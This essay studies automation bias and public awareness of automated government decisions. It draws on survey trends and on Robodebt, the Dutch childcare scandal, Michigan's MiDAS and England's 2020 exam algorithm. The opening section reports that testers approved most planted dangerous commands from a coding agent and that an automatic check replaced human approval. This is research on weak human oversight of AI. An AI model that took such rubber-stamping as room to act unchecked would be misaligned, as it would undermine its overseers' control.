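Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Claude Code offers a rare chance to see it grow with repetition. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of the program's requests for permission. That figure alone is weak evidence of automation bias, since most of the requests were probably harmless. A caseworker who approves 97% of a system's letters might likewise be using a system that is right 97% of the time.

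To find out whether people were checking requests, the company had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers and swapped one request in each session for a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session, and about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests. They were working on a test project and may have been less careful than they would be with their own code. The company was also arguing for an automatic check to replace human approval.

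Testers let through about 83% of the dangerous commands before they had much time to get used to anything, and this rose to about 95% with repetition. Habituation, in which people respond less to something because they have met it repeatedly, could explain the increase, but so could tiredness. Testing people again the next morning could help distinguish the two, because a tired tester should have recovered by then and a habituated one might not have.

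Users were much choosier about larger decisions, rejecting 39% of the whole plans that the program presented for approval. Plans are more open to disagreement than single commands, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that reviewers pay more attention to a few important questions than to hundreds of small ones, the kind that gradual delegation tends to produce.

In August 2026 Anthropic made the automatic check the default for most individual and team plans, partly because people were approving nearly everything anyway. Its users may be safer as a result, since the check blocked far more of the dangerous commands than the testers did. But the same reasoning could lead to a worse outcome at the benefits office. If caseworkers almost never cancel a letter, a manager could argue that the office hardly needs them and cut their number from ten to one without adding another check. When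 the people who run a system get used to it, the people it makes decisions about can lose protection, even though they have had no chance to get used to it themselves.

### People whom software decides about

Experiments suggest that aversion to software is fading. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) pooled 440 results from 76,142 participants in two decades of experiments on how consumers respond to AI. On average, people rated AI 0.21 standard deviations less favourably than the human alternative, which means the human would get the higher rating in about 56 of 100 random pairs of ratings. This small gap narrowed over the years and was close to zero in the most recent ones, especially in judgements of competence and performance.

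Polls in several countries suggest the opposite. Baumann and colleagues put the same questions to about 1,500 Swiss adults in early 2022 and a similar number in mid-2023, covering seven uses of AI: detecting fake news, setting insurance premiums, granting loans, diagnosing illness, choosing whom to interview for a job, ending a medical therapy and releasing prisoners. The Ada Lovelace Institute asked the British public about AI in welfare decisions twice, about two years apart. Pew Research Center has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited.

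| Source | What the figure measures | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Not all AI is created equal* | How far people rate AI below the human alternative, in standard deviations | 0.21 on average over two decades | Close to 0 in the most recent years |
| Baumann and colleagues, Switzerland | Share who find an AI decision "not acceptable at all" | 24% in early 2022 | 30% in mid-2023 |
| Baumann and colleagues, Switzerland | Share who think only a human should decide | 18% in early 2022 | 26% in mid-2023 |
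| Ada Lovelace Institute, United Kingdom | Share concerned about AI that assesses eligibility for benefits | 44% in 2022/23 | 59% in autumn 2024 |
| Pew Research Center, United States | Share more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 38% in December 2022 | 52% in August 2023 and 50% in June 2025 |

The Swiss change came partly from people who already disapproved becoming more strongly opposed. The share who found AI decisions "rather" unacceptable or rejected them outright rose from 47% to 52%, a smaller increase than for outright rejection alone. Support for letting AI decide while a human always checks fell from 30% to 26%, but support for AI as an adviser hardly changed. University graduates' views stayed much the same, while people with less education became more critical. Women's acceptance fell significantly in five of the seven scenarios, while men's fell significantly only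 for loans.

Loans and insurance premiums are a good test of whether living with automated decisions makes people accept them, because lenders and insurers were using statistical formulas long before anyone called them AI. But on a four-point scale where a higher score means more human control, the average rose from 2.33 to 2.58 for insurance and from 2.55 to 2.81 for loans. Perhaps people had not got used to credit scoring because, as earlier surveys of awareness found, most of them didn't know about it.

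### Why the trends can all be true

The experiments measure how people rate AI against a human, the Swiss survey measures whether people think AI should make the decision, and the British and American polls measure worry. The same person can become less averse to software and more worried about it. Suppose that in 2021 a woman thinks a computer would handle her benefits claim worse than a caseworker, but isn't worried because she can't imagine the office using one. By 2024 she has used a chatbot and thinks a computer might do the job just as well, so she now expects the office to use one and wonders whom she would complain to.

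Experimenters measure aversion to software as the gap between people's ratings of human and automated decisions, and that gap can close without people coming to like the software more. Suppose people rate decisions from 1 to 7, with a standard deviation of 1.5. At first they rate the caseworker 4.3 and the software 4.0, a gap of 0.2 standard deviations. Some years later, after long delays and bad publicity, they rate both at 3.6. The measured aversion has disappeared, but people think less of the software than they did before, and a researcher who reported only the gap would miss that decline.

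People's responses also depend on what kind of automation they have in mind. The pooled experiments studied consumers, who can often switch to another company, and responses were more negative in transport and public safety than in business and management. The polls that show growing rejection or worry ask either about consequential decisions or about AI in general.

The same division appears within one survey in a German series, where people seem fairly relaxed about AI that they use themselves and less so about AI that others might use on them. Marcinkowski, Lünich and colleagues (2026), in *Monitor Digital Working Society*, surveyed 1,651 people in July 2025 and found slightly more awareness and acceptance than at the start of that year, especially among people with jobs. In the next report in the series, Marcinkowski, Keller and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,647 people in January 2026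 and found that they still took a slightly positive view of what AI meant for their own occupation. But reservations had grown about some uses in society, particularly state security and political decisions. People were also much more likely to worry that AI would replace human work in general than to fear for their own jobs.

The Digital Democracy Centre, a Danish university research centre, found that Danes used more AI between 2022 and 2025 but remained sceptical about its spread in society. In the Netherlands, *Algoritme vertrouwensmonitor 2024* (2025), a yearly survey by the consultancy KPMG, reported that both awareness of algorithms and trust in them had grown. Worry is therefore not growing everywhere. However, KPMG advises organisations on technology, so a second source would be useful. KPMG also asked about trust, which may not change in step with acceptance.

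### Why aversion might be fading

People getting used to software is only one possible cause of the shrinking gap in experiments.

The studies themselves may have changed. Responses to robots and other AI with a physical form were more negative than responses to AI assistants or plain algorithms. Suppose people always rate robots 0.40 standard deviations below a human and assistants 0.05 below. If 60% of early experiments use robots, the average gap is 0.26. If only 10% of later ones do, it is 0.085, so the gap shrinks by two-thirds without any change in people's attitudes. The effect of these labels is uncertain, though, because Qin and colleagues' meta-analysis found more appreciation for physical robots than for algorithms. The gap was also smaller in more realistic experiments, so a move towards realism over the years would also reduce the average. Repeating an old experiment with its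 original wording, task and kind of participant would test this explanation. If it is right, aversion should be as large as it was the first time.

Software also got better, and people who think a computer does a task well have less reason to avoid it. The narrowing was clearest for judgements of competence, as one would expect if better software were the cause. If it were, the gap should have closed mostly for tasks at which software improved, such as translation or writing, and hardly at all for others. Researchers could also repeat Dietvorst and colleagues' admissions task with the same statistical model, which makes the same errors today as it did in 2015. If people still abandoned the model after seeing its mistakes, they would not have become more tolerant of error.

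Habituation in the strict sense would mean that people who had met many automated decisions minded them less than people who had met few, even where the software was equally good. This is hard to study with ordinary surveys, because people who dislike software avoid it when they can, so those who use it most were probably the most willing to begin with. The comparison suggested earlier, between two regional offices, one of which automated years before the other, would largely avoid this problem, because claimants don't usually choose their office.

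People might also have given up. Someone who expects every bank and office to use software may see little point in saying she prefers a human. Pew found in 2024 that most Americans already feel they have little or no say in this. Resigned and contented people would give the same rating, but they should behave differently when their preference can affect what happens. An office could offer applicants a human decision if they wait an extra week. Contented people would mostly take the faster answer, and resigned people would often choose to wait. A few applicants might choose the human out of curiosity or because they wanted a delay, but not enough to spoil the test.

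These causes can operate together, but separating them matters before treating less aversion as approval. Better software gives people a good reason to change their minds, whereas people who are resigned to automated decisions haven't changed theirs.

### One conspicuous event or a slow spread?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, between the two Swiss surveys, so the growth in worry about automated decisions may not be a response to the spread of automation itself. By the second survey, 96% of respondents had heard of ChatGPT and about 45% had at least tried it. The share of Swiss news articles that mentioned AI tripled over the period Baumann and colleagues examined, and members of parliament raised the subject much more often. The researchers suspect that stories about chatbots' errors and biases made people more sceptical, but they say their study doesn't establish a cause.

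Swiss support for human-only decisions probably rose faster after 2022 than before, though two surveys alone can't distinguish a sudden jump from a steady climb. Support rose by 7.5 percentage points in the 17 months between the surveys. If it had always risen at that pace, it would have been zero in the late summer of 2018. That is implausible, because in May 2018 the Bertelsmann Stiftung had reported that people in neighbouring Germany were uneasy about algorithms.

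The jump is clearer in Pew's longer series. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI was 37% in 2021 and 38% in December 2022, only weeks after ChatGPT's release, when many people had yet to try it. Over the next eight months it rose 14 points, to 52%. Banks and welfare offices did not change how they made decisions nearly as abruptly.

The British figures also support this conclusion. Concern about AI in welfare decisions rose by 15 points, but awareness of it stayed at about 18%. If people who had heard of the software were as concerned as everyone else in the first survey, and all of them were concerned by the second, they would account for only 10 of the 15 points. The rest must have come from people who had never heard of the software until the questionnaire described it. Their opinion of it most likely came from what they thought of AI in general.

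People's idea of AI probably changed as well. The Swiss questionnaire gave voice assistants, self-driving cars and facial recognition as examples of AI, and included an instruction not to think of the machines in the *Terminator* films. Even so, someone who answered in 2023 may have pictured a chatbot that invents facts and objected to it deciding on a loan. Baumann and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that public ideas of AI had shifted. If so, the increase is weaker evidence than it seems of what a bank's customers think of an ordinary credit score.

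After the jump, worry in the United States stayed high but stopped rising. Pew recorded 52% in 2023, 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025, while chatbot use grew. Habituation alone should have reduced worry over those two years, and if people had kept track of how much software was doing, they should perhaps have become more worried. Worry may have levelled off because people had made up their minds. A shifting baseline would also produce roughly this pattern if worry depended on the change people felt and AI spread at a steady pace, as in the earlier example of an office that automates another 4% of its cases each year.

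### Following the same people

The Swiss and British researchers drew a new sample for each survey, so their figures can't show how individuals changed. Pew uses a standing panel, and many of the same Americans probably answered in both December 2022 and August 2023, but the percentages above show only the net change. In Switzerland, where outright rejection rose from 24% to 30%, 6% of people may have turned against AI while nobody moved the other way, or 16% may have turned against it while 10% stopped rejecting it. The second case would mean that many people were getting used to it.

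AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on public values in a society that relies on algorithms, is in a better position to find out. The University of Amsterdam (2024) announced in May that AlgoSoc would interview the same respondents about AI and automated decisions every six months. AlgoSoc's *AI Opinion Monitor* lists five survey waves between March 2024 and May 2026, each with around 4,000 members of an established panel, on health, justice and the media.

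In the first wave, 70% of respondents did not use generative AI. Many of them have probably started since, so researchers can measure how each new user's trust in automated decisions changed after she began to use a chatbot, and compare her with people who never began. If familiarity with chatbots makes people more accepting of software that decides about them, trust should rise first among the new users. The groups will differ in other ways, since people choose whether to use a chatbot, but the researchers will at least know what each person thought beforehand.

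The wording of the questions may affect what the panel can show. AlgoSoc introduces automated decision-making as computer programs that make decisions "that used to be made by people". This is clear and accurate, but it reminds respondents just before they answer that people once made these decisions. Those who had forgotten might then be more critical than they are in ordinary life. Leaving the phrase out for a random half of the panel would show how much difference it makes.

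AlgoSoc's waves all took place after ChatGPT appeared, so they can't show what people thought before it. But LISS Data Archive's *Algorithmic Decision Making Systems* records two earlier surveys of the same Dutch panel about automated decisions, one in June 2019, to which 2,722 of 3,241 selected members responded, and another in July 2020. If enough of those people are still on the panel, and the old and new questions are similar enough, researchers could follow individuals from before ChatGPT to 2026. They could then see whether the people who objected in 2019 still do, and whether those who objected most have stopped answering.

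## What has made the public notice?

Nearly half of the Pittsburgh residents who had heard of a public algorithm said they had heard of it from the news. But journalists seldom report that software has begun to make a decision. They report decisions that have gone badly wrong, and only some of those. This section compares four notorious cases by what officials handed over and in which steps, how long it took to become a public matter, who raised the alarm, and what turned complaints into news.

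### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government tried to recover overpaid welfare benefits through a scheme nicknamed Robodebt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, heard 115 witnesses and made 57 recommendations. In the report's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Holmes explains that the scheme grew out of an older one.

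For years, officials had compared the income welfare claimants declared with the income employers reported to the tax office. They treated a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. Each year compliance officers checked about 20,000 of the most suspicious files and contacted the claimants. If that didn't explain the difference, they made the employer supply detailed pay records before deciding whether to demand money. The new scheme kept the comparison but changed almost every later step.

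| Part of the process | Before | Under Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of a debt | Pay details from the employer or claimant | The employer's figure from the tax office, unconfirmed |
| Who had to establish the facts | A compliance officer | The claimant |
| Spreading income evenly over fortnights | Occasionally, often with the claimant's agreement | Automatically, if the claimant supplied nothing that the system accepted |
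| Human involvement | An officer worked on each file | As little as possible |
| Period under review | One year at a time | Several years, going back about five |

Averaging, or spreading income evenly, caused most of the harm because the law based benefits on what a person earned in each fortnight. Suppose a student receives $500 a fortnight for half a year while she earns nothing, then takes a job and earns $26,000 in the other half. She has declared everything correctly and owes nothing. But if her employer didn't tell the tax office when in the year she worked, the software divides $26,000 by 26 and assumes she earned $1,000 every fortnight. If that is too much to qualify for the benefit, she appears to owe all 13 payments, or $6,500, and the system could add a 10% penalty.

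The government announced the scheme in the Budget of May 2015, in a package that it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, and during the 2016 election campaign it promised to extend the scheme. But it left out the averaging. In-house lawyers at the social services department had warned in 2014 that averaging might conflict with the law. The proposal that Cabinet approved did not mention averaging and stated, falsely, that the way income was assessed would not change. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that an official in the department that ran the scheme had intentionally misled colleagues in the social services department while they prepared the proposal. A voter who followed politics closely could have known about the scheme and approved of it without knowing how it would work.

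Officials introduced the scheme in stages. In 2015 they ran pilots and a manual version in which staff still handled the cases but relied on the tax office's figure if a claimant didn't reply. In June 2016 a tribunal member upheld a debt based on averaging and called the method reasonable without fortnightly figures. Staff were therefore using averaging, which a court later rejected, well before most Australians heard of it. In July 2016 the department opened an online system to about 1,000 people, and in September it began sending 20,000 notices a week. According to the Australian Senate, that had previously been about a year's workload. Scott Britton, a manager who had resisted the launch because of unsolved faults, was on leave at the time and soon found a job in another department.

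Only about 40% of people in the pilots had responded, so the department could expect to apply averaging to most of the rest. Designers had left the compliance team's phone number off the letters to push people online, and many letters went to addresses that were several years old. By 27 January 2017 the department had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, 76% of those the online system had dealt with.

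The jump in numbers may explain why people noticed in late 2016 something that had begun in 2015. If one in every 500 people facing such a review wrote to their member of parliament, the old pace of 20,000 cases a year would produce 40 letters a year, too few to reach most of the 150 members of Australia's House of Representatives. At 20,000 cases a week, there would be 520 letters in three months, or three to four for each member on average. A member who has received four letters can start asking whether the problem is more than one person's muddle.

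Something like this seems to have happened. Front-line staff had doubts first, and in August 2016 the department circulated a video interview to reassure them. In October the Ombudsman's office, which investigates complaints about government, received so many complaints that it began to track them as one issue. On 6 December an independent member of parliament, Andrew Wilkie, went to the press after constituents brought him debt notices that made no sense to them. Complaints about welfare debts and data matching almost tripled that month. Reporters could now describe families who received a debt notice at Christmas, people who first heard of their debt from a collector, and a young man's suicide.

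Activists on Twitter gathered these stories in one place. According to The Conversation's *The rise of robodebt*, about 100 accounts wrote half of the early posts, and about 10,000 others joined in. The activists' hashtag, #NotMyDebt, first trended on 26 December, almost three weeks after Wilkie's press release, so they didn't discover the problem, but they gave it a memorable name. Services Australia, the agency that now pays benefits, lists four official names for successive versions of the scheme, among them "Online Compliance Intervention" and "Employment Income Confirmation". A claimant who had trouble with one version was unlikely to guess that someone else's trouble with another had the same cause.

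Officials replied that nothing had changed. In January 2017 they told Barry Jackson, who was running the department over the holidays, that the department had used this approach for about 30 years. A briefing written that week described averaging as "not a new process". This was partly true, because officials had long matched data and sometimes averaged income. But that same week the minister responsible, Alan Tudge, told the prime minister that a "key methodological change" in July 2015 had put more of the onus on claimants. Officials who change a process in steps can nearly always defend it this way, because they can find a precedent for each part. Jackson was unconvinced and asked what legal authority the department had for averaging.

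News coverage began within three months of the mass letters, but the scheme continued for almost three more years. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the system calculated debts accurately from the information available to it. Ministers cited his report against journalists, academics and a Senate committee that had reached the opposite conclusion. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since found that a senior official in the social services department intentionally misled the Ombudsman during his investigation.

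The appeal process also kept the problem out of sight. Some tribunal members cancelled debts because averaging alone could not prove them, but the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so later claimants didn't learn of them. The department corrected those cases and refunded the claimants, but kept averaging everyone else's income. In November 2016 its lawyers advised giving up a debt of $2,495 before a higher-level hearing, partly because defending it would cost more than the debt and partly because the averaging method itself might come up at the hearing.

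The scheme ended after two claimants went to court, as Victoria Legal Aid's *Learning from the failures of Robodebt* describes. Its client Madeleine Masterton went to the Federal Court in February 2019, and the department recalculated her debt as zero in the hope of ending the case. In September the government's Solicitor-General advised that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence. In November the government agreed to a court declaration to the same effect in the case of another client, Deanna Amato, and on 19 November it announced that it would stop raising debts from averaged income alone. It later repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.75 billion. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. This figure is presumably higher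 because many victims had not paid anything that the government could return.

### Parents, the unemployed and a year group of pupils

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud between 2004 and 2019. It sometimes made them repay everything they had ever received because of the smallest mistake, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the authority introduced a risk classification model in 2013 that scored applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate. In *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), Amnesty objects mainly that the model treated a lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. The authority therefore used software to select suspects, much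 as in step three of the hypothetical benefits office. The full-repayment rule was older, and officials could apply it without software.

The Dutch case took much longer to become public than Robodebt. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), a report by a committee of the Dutch House of Representatives, traces warnings inside the government back to August 2013. The National Ombudsman reported on several hundred families in August 2017, but officials treated this as an isolated case that they had already resolved. An advisory committee found institutional bias in November 2019, and further reports in March 2020 showed that the problem was much wider. The entire government resigned in January 2021, as DutchNews' *Full-scale parliamentary inquiry into child benefits scandal* (2021) recounts.

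Journalists helped to expose the harm done by the Dutch policy against fraud, but they had also helped to bring that policy about. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of a second committee, concluded that members of parliament and journalists had helped to drive the harsh approach. NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (2024) adds that, according to the committee, the political climate had become so harsh that the pursuit of supposed fraudsters went largely unnoticed for years. Newspapers that have demanded a crackdown may be slow to investigate whom it harms.

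Michigan handed over more of the decision than the Dutch did. Its unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to decide whether benefit recipients had committed fraud. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) covers accusations against 49,910 people between October 2013 and August 2015. Judging by FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016), local television was reporting on innocent people fined tens of thousands of dollars by about the spring of 2015, so the system ran for roughly a year and a half before it became news. A state audit followed in April 2016, and a congressman, Sander Levin, pressed for a review of every case. The agency had already stopped letting the software make fraud findings by itself in August 2015.

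Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that 93% of the findings were wrong. People still cite this figure, but it came from a review of only some of the cases. The full review covered the 62,784 cases in which people had not appealed.

| How the agency had made its finding of fraud | Cases | Reversed on review |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

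Together these come to about 44,000 reversals, or 70%, the figure in WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). In most of them the person had received too much money but had not meant to cheat. The software may therefore have been fairly good at spotting overpayments and very bad at judging intent, a task many people would expect a human to do. Investigators did better, although they may have received different kinds of cases, and the agency still later withdrew more than four in ten of their fraud findings.

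These cases also suggest that a lack of complaints doesn't mean a lack of harm. The agency resolved 4,955 fraud cases from the period through appeals, about 7% of the total. Most people in the other 93% had good reason to object but didn't. Some may not have understood the accusation or received the letter, and others may have been ashamed. A Dutch victim told the second committee that most people around her still don't know the government labelled her a fraudster.

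The public noticed far more quickly when an algorithm adjusted exam grades in England. The government cancelled the 2020 summer exams because of the pandemic, and schools instead submitted estimated grades and ranked their pupils. Ofqual, the exams regulator, then used an algorithm to adjust the grades, partly according to each school's past results. A whole year group received its A-level results on one morning in August, and many pupils found that the algorithm had lowered the grade their teachers had proposed. Pupils protested, newspapers had thousands of cases to choose from, and within the week the government went back to the teachers' grades. Two years later, Carnegie UK's *New government technologies need more scrutiny* (2022) mentioned exam algorithms among the country's high-profile controversies over automated systems.

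| Case | What software took over | Time before it was widely known | Who raised the alarm | What turned complaints into news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Calculating and demanding debts | Over a year from the first pilots, three months from the mass letters | Claimants, staff, a member of parliament, activists | A sudden flood of cases before Christmas |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Choosing which parents to suspect | Four years from the risk model to the Ombudsman's report | Parents, some officials, the Ombudsman | Reports showing that the cases were not isolated |
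| MiDAS | Finding people guilty of fraud | About a year and a half | Claimants, local reporters, a congressman | Repeated stories about individuals, then official error rates |
| England's exam grades | Adjusting teachers' grades | Hours | Pupils, parents, teachers | Everyone received a result at the same time |

### Sixty-one systems that governments stopped

Four scandals can't show how systems usually come to public attention. For *Automating Public Services* (2022), Redden, Brand and colleagues asked experts in several countries for examples of automated systems that public bodies had paused or cancelled, and searched press reports and government documents for more. They found 61 in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand, including 32 in policing and justice and 12 in benefit fraud detection. They recorded the reasons for each cancellation, and there was usually more than one.

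| Reason that contributed to the cancellation | Systems, out of 61 |
|---|---|
| Officials or politicians doubted that the system worked | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society groups | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Official concern about privacy, fairness or discrimination | 13 |
| Critical review by a government body | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
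| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |
| Other | 5 |
| The company withdrew the system | 3 |

The most common reason for cancelling a system is that it doesn't work, which the public doesn't need to notice. An office can try a tool and drop it without telling anyone, and it could do the same with a tool that harmed people. Press coverage matters more once a system is in operation. It contributed to 17 of the 31 cancellations at that stage, and Redden and colleagues found that in many cases reporters had revealed a system that few people had known about.

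Nine of the 19 legal actions were city council votes to ban facial recognition or predictive policing, so the total overstates the role of the courts. Most of the lawsuits were class actions by people a system had harmed, or were brought by unions and civil liberties groups. Robodebt fits this pattern, since a publicly funded legal aid body represented both Masterton and Amato. A claimant with a debt of $2,495 would be unlikely to pay for a Federal Court case herself.

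Redden and colleagues acknowledge that their list may be incomplete. Because they searched press reports, they were also more likely to find systems that the press had criticised. If they had been able to search offices' internal records, the share of cancellations involving journalists would almost certainly have been lower.

### Sudden harm or transferred authority?

One hypothesis that accounts for much of this is that the public notices harm that is sudden, visible and widespread, but pays little attention to how much authority officials have handed over. England's exam-grading algorithm is the clearest example. It was used for one summer and relied on teachers' rankings, yet it met with national outrage. The Dutch student grants office automated its decisions without a comparable debate.

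Robodebt comes closest to a test of whether a sudden increase in cases makes the public notice, because the department relied on averaging in both 2015 and 2016 but sent out far more notices in late 2016. Complaints and coverage rose with the number of notices, not with the earlier shift in the burden of proof. However, the online system also had faults, such as deleting income that people had already declared, and it replaced staff who might have caught some absurd results. The sudden increase in notices was probably the main cause of the attention, but this comparison can't separate its effect from those of the online system.

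MiDAS fits less well. Michigan gave the software almost complete authority over some findings, and the harm was severe from the beginning, yet it took about a year and a half to become news. The accusations were spread over 22 months, or just over 2,000 people a month in a state of about ten million. Each person received a letter about their own supposed fraud, which most people would not show their neighbours. The same amount of harm is much easier to see when people can compare their experience with that of others. English pupils who opened disappointing results were surrounded by friends opening theirs, and could also compare their grades with their teachers' predictions.

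When harm is scattered, people who see many cases can help make it visible. Wilkie's staff, the Ombudsman's complaints team and a television station that invites viewers to report problems all received complaints from people who didn't know one another. Whether scattered harm becomes public may depend on how many people are in a position to see many cases and whether they talk to journalists. That would help explain why Michigan's claimants came to public attention earlier than the Dutch parents, whose cases officials kept treating as exceptions.

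The hypothesis also fails to explain 18 of the 61 cancellations. These were pre-emptive bans or moratoriums, many of them on police use of facial recognition. Redden and colleagues note that years of campaigning preceded the city bans they studied. Some police forces may already have tried the technology through an outside company, so it is unclear whether every ban came before any harm. But in some places people objected to the delegated authority itself. Campaigners could point to wrongful arrests elsewhere and to research showing that the software made more mistakes with women and people of colour. Facial recognition is also unusually well known, at least in Britain.

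Albania's "AI minister" attracted attention without causing any harm. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that a virtual assistant called Diella would become minister for public procurement. The announcement made headlines around the world, although it was unclear what, if anything, the software would decide. Diella had a name, a face and a title that normally belongs to a person. A ranking tool in a procurement office could have far more influence over who wins a contract without anyone writing about it.

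People can notice a transfer of authority when someone campaigns against it or announces it with enough ceremony. Otherwise, they usually notice only after it causes harm, and they notice soonest when the harm is sudden and affects many people at once. The hypothesis therefore seems to predict how soon a system becomes a scandal better than whether it ever will. The Dutch case was the slowest of the four and the only one that brought down a government.

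### Systems that stay quiet

The British welfare department's risk models have appeared in the news repeatedly without becoming a scandal on the scale of Robodebt. According to Big Brother Watch's *Welfare Data Watch*, one model profiled around a million people in a year who sought advance payments of Universal Credit. The campaign group also says the department went to court to try to keep details of the model's data risks secret. Campaigners have an interest in describing such a system at its worst, but reporters have also covered the department's algorithms. The group lists a BBC story from 2021, a *Guardian* story from June 2024 about 200,000 people whom an algorithm had wrongly flagged, and a *Computer Weekly* story from July 2025.

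The Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, in which 18% of respondents had heard of AI in welfare decisions, began four months after the *Guardian* story. The survey asked about eligibility, so it may have missed some people who had read the story, which was about fraud. But there are also clear reasons why the story didn't spread. Someone flagged by a model may only experience a delay or a request for more documents, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary bureaucracy. They have no reason to compare experiences with the roughly 200,000 others, and they have not received a demand for thousands of pounds.

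In Denmark, too, an outside group raised the alarm. Fortune's *Denmark's renowned safety net turns into a political battleground* (2024) reports Amnesty's criticism of the algorithms that Danish authorities use to look for welfare fraud. One of them uses nationality, among other factors, to look for people who have moved abroad while still claiming benefits. Amnesty found that 90% of the cases opened because of it did not turn out to be fraud.

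Denmark's error rate is close to the 85% of MiDAS's unaided findings that Michigan reversed, but the errors affected people very differently. Denmark's software opened investigations, so an innocent person might face intrusive questions and then hear no more. Michigan's software reached verdicts, and innocent people were fined. Two systems that are wrong equally often can therefore provoke very different amounts of public complaint, depending on how much control humans have. Complaints are a useful warning about software that decides alone, but a poor one about software that only chooses whom to investigate.

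The public is less likely to notice systems that work well. If a computer calculates a student grant correctly every year, reporters have no story, even though officials may have handed over the entire decision. Scandals are therefore a poor guide to how often automated decisions go wrong. Studying only scandals would make errors seem typical, and a minister could mistake a lack of scandals for evidence that the decisions are usually right.

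The hypothesis about sudden harm has the same selection problem. Suppose researchers collect 18 scandals and find that the harm was abrupt in ten and gradual in eight. Two very different situations could produce that list.

| | Harmful systems, abrupt | Share that became scandals | Harmful systems, gradual | Share that became scandals | Scandals on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suddenness matters a great deal | 20 | 50% | 80 | 10% | 10 abrupt, 8 gradual |
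| Suddenness makes no difference | 50 | 20% | 40 | 20% | 10 abrupt, 8 gradual |

In the world where suddenness matters, 72 gradual systems are doing harm that nobody has reported, compared with 32 in the other world. Nobody can tell from the list of scandals which world they are in without knowing how many harmful systems there were to begin with. Researchers could find out by drawing, say, 200 systems at random from government purchasing records, checking a sample of each system's decisions for errors, and recording which systems ever attracted complaints or press coverage. This would be expensive, and the offices with the most to hide would be the least willing to share their files. Redden and colleagues had difficulty even learning which systems existed.

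### Did people notice the delegation, or only the harm?

The Dutch public learned of the harm well before most people could have learned much about the software. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, a month after the parliamentary committee delivered its report on parents who had lost their money, ministers who had ignored warnings and judges who had not protected anyone. The committee's remit did not include the risk profiles that used nationality, which the data protection authority had investigated separately. *Xenophobic Machines*, the Amnesty report that did most to make the case known abroad as a scandal about algorithms, came out that October.

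Australians could tell from the name "Robodebt" that a machine had sent the letters, and they probably found that easier to resent than a formula. But the court declaration that ended the scheme concerned income averaging, and the debts would have been just as unlawful if clerks had done the averaging with calculators. Automation mattered mainly because it let the department repeat the mistake 20,000 times a week, with nobody in a position to see that a particular result was ridiculous. People who remember Robodebt as a computer fault have noticed the delegation but may have misunderstood what was wrong with it.

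The remedies responded to the harm. Australia stopped raising debts from averaged income alone and repaid the money, and England went back to teachers' grades. Michigan did increase human control, by requiring trained staff to investigate and decide every fraud case. However, 44% of the earlier findings that involved an investigator were also wrong, so putting a person back would not have been enough by itself.

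English pupils are the most likely to have noticed both the delegation and its result, because they knew from the start that an algorithm had produced their grades and had a human alternative to compare it with. It is still hard to know which of the two they objected to, since many would presumably have been content with an algorithm that raised their grades. A survey, ideally in the week the government withdrew the grades, could have separated the two objections by asking pupils whose grades had gone up, down or stayed the same whether software should have had any part in the decision.

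## Do notices and public registers make people aware?

Australian welfare claimants and Dutch parents mostly learned about the systems used to assess them after those systems had done harm. Lawmakers have two main tools for telling people sooner. A notice tells a person that software will help decide her case or already has. An algorithm register is a public list of the automated systems an authority uses.

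A notice should make the person affected aware that software is involved, so that she can ask questions or object, and it fails if she doesn't read it. A register can succeed even if no claimant opens it, as long as a journalist, researcher or lawyer does and tells other people. Neither is designed to show how a system changes, since each describes the system as it was when an official filled in the form.

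### What organisations must tell people

Under Article 13 of the GDPR, an organisation that collects someone's data must tell them what it will do with the data and why. If it will make a decision that Article 22 covers, meaning a solely automated one with legal or similarly significant effects, it must also say so and give meaningful information about the logic and likely consequences. Organisations may make such decisions only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. The person can usually contest the result, give their side and ask for a human to intervene.

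The word "solely" therefore limits what organisations must tell people as well as what they may do. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024), advised the government that people must always be able to find out about automated decisions and get an explanation. But DGDOO (2026), the Dutch directorate for digital government, points out that under the same advice, software that only selects files does not count as making the decision, provided that consequences follow only after meaningful human intervention. This applies to the hypothetical benefits office at step three, when software ranks 40,000 claimants and caseworkers review the top 1,000. Claimants would get general information about their data, but Article 22 would not entitle them to learn that a score had singled them out.

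The EU's AI Act closes part of this gap. It lists "high-risk" uses of AI, including many in public benefits, credit and hiring, and requires organisations to tell people when such a system makes or helps to make decisions about them. People who think such a decision has harmed them can also ask what role the system played. The Act does not cover software that only follows rules written by people, so it would not cover the benefits office's flags for savings above the legal limit or, probably, Robodebt's income averaging.

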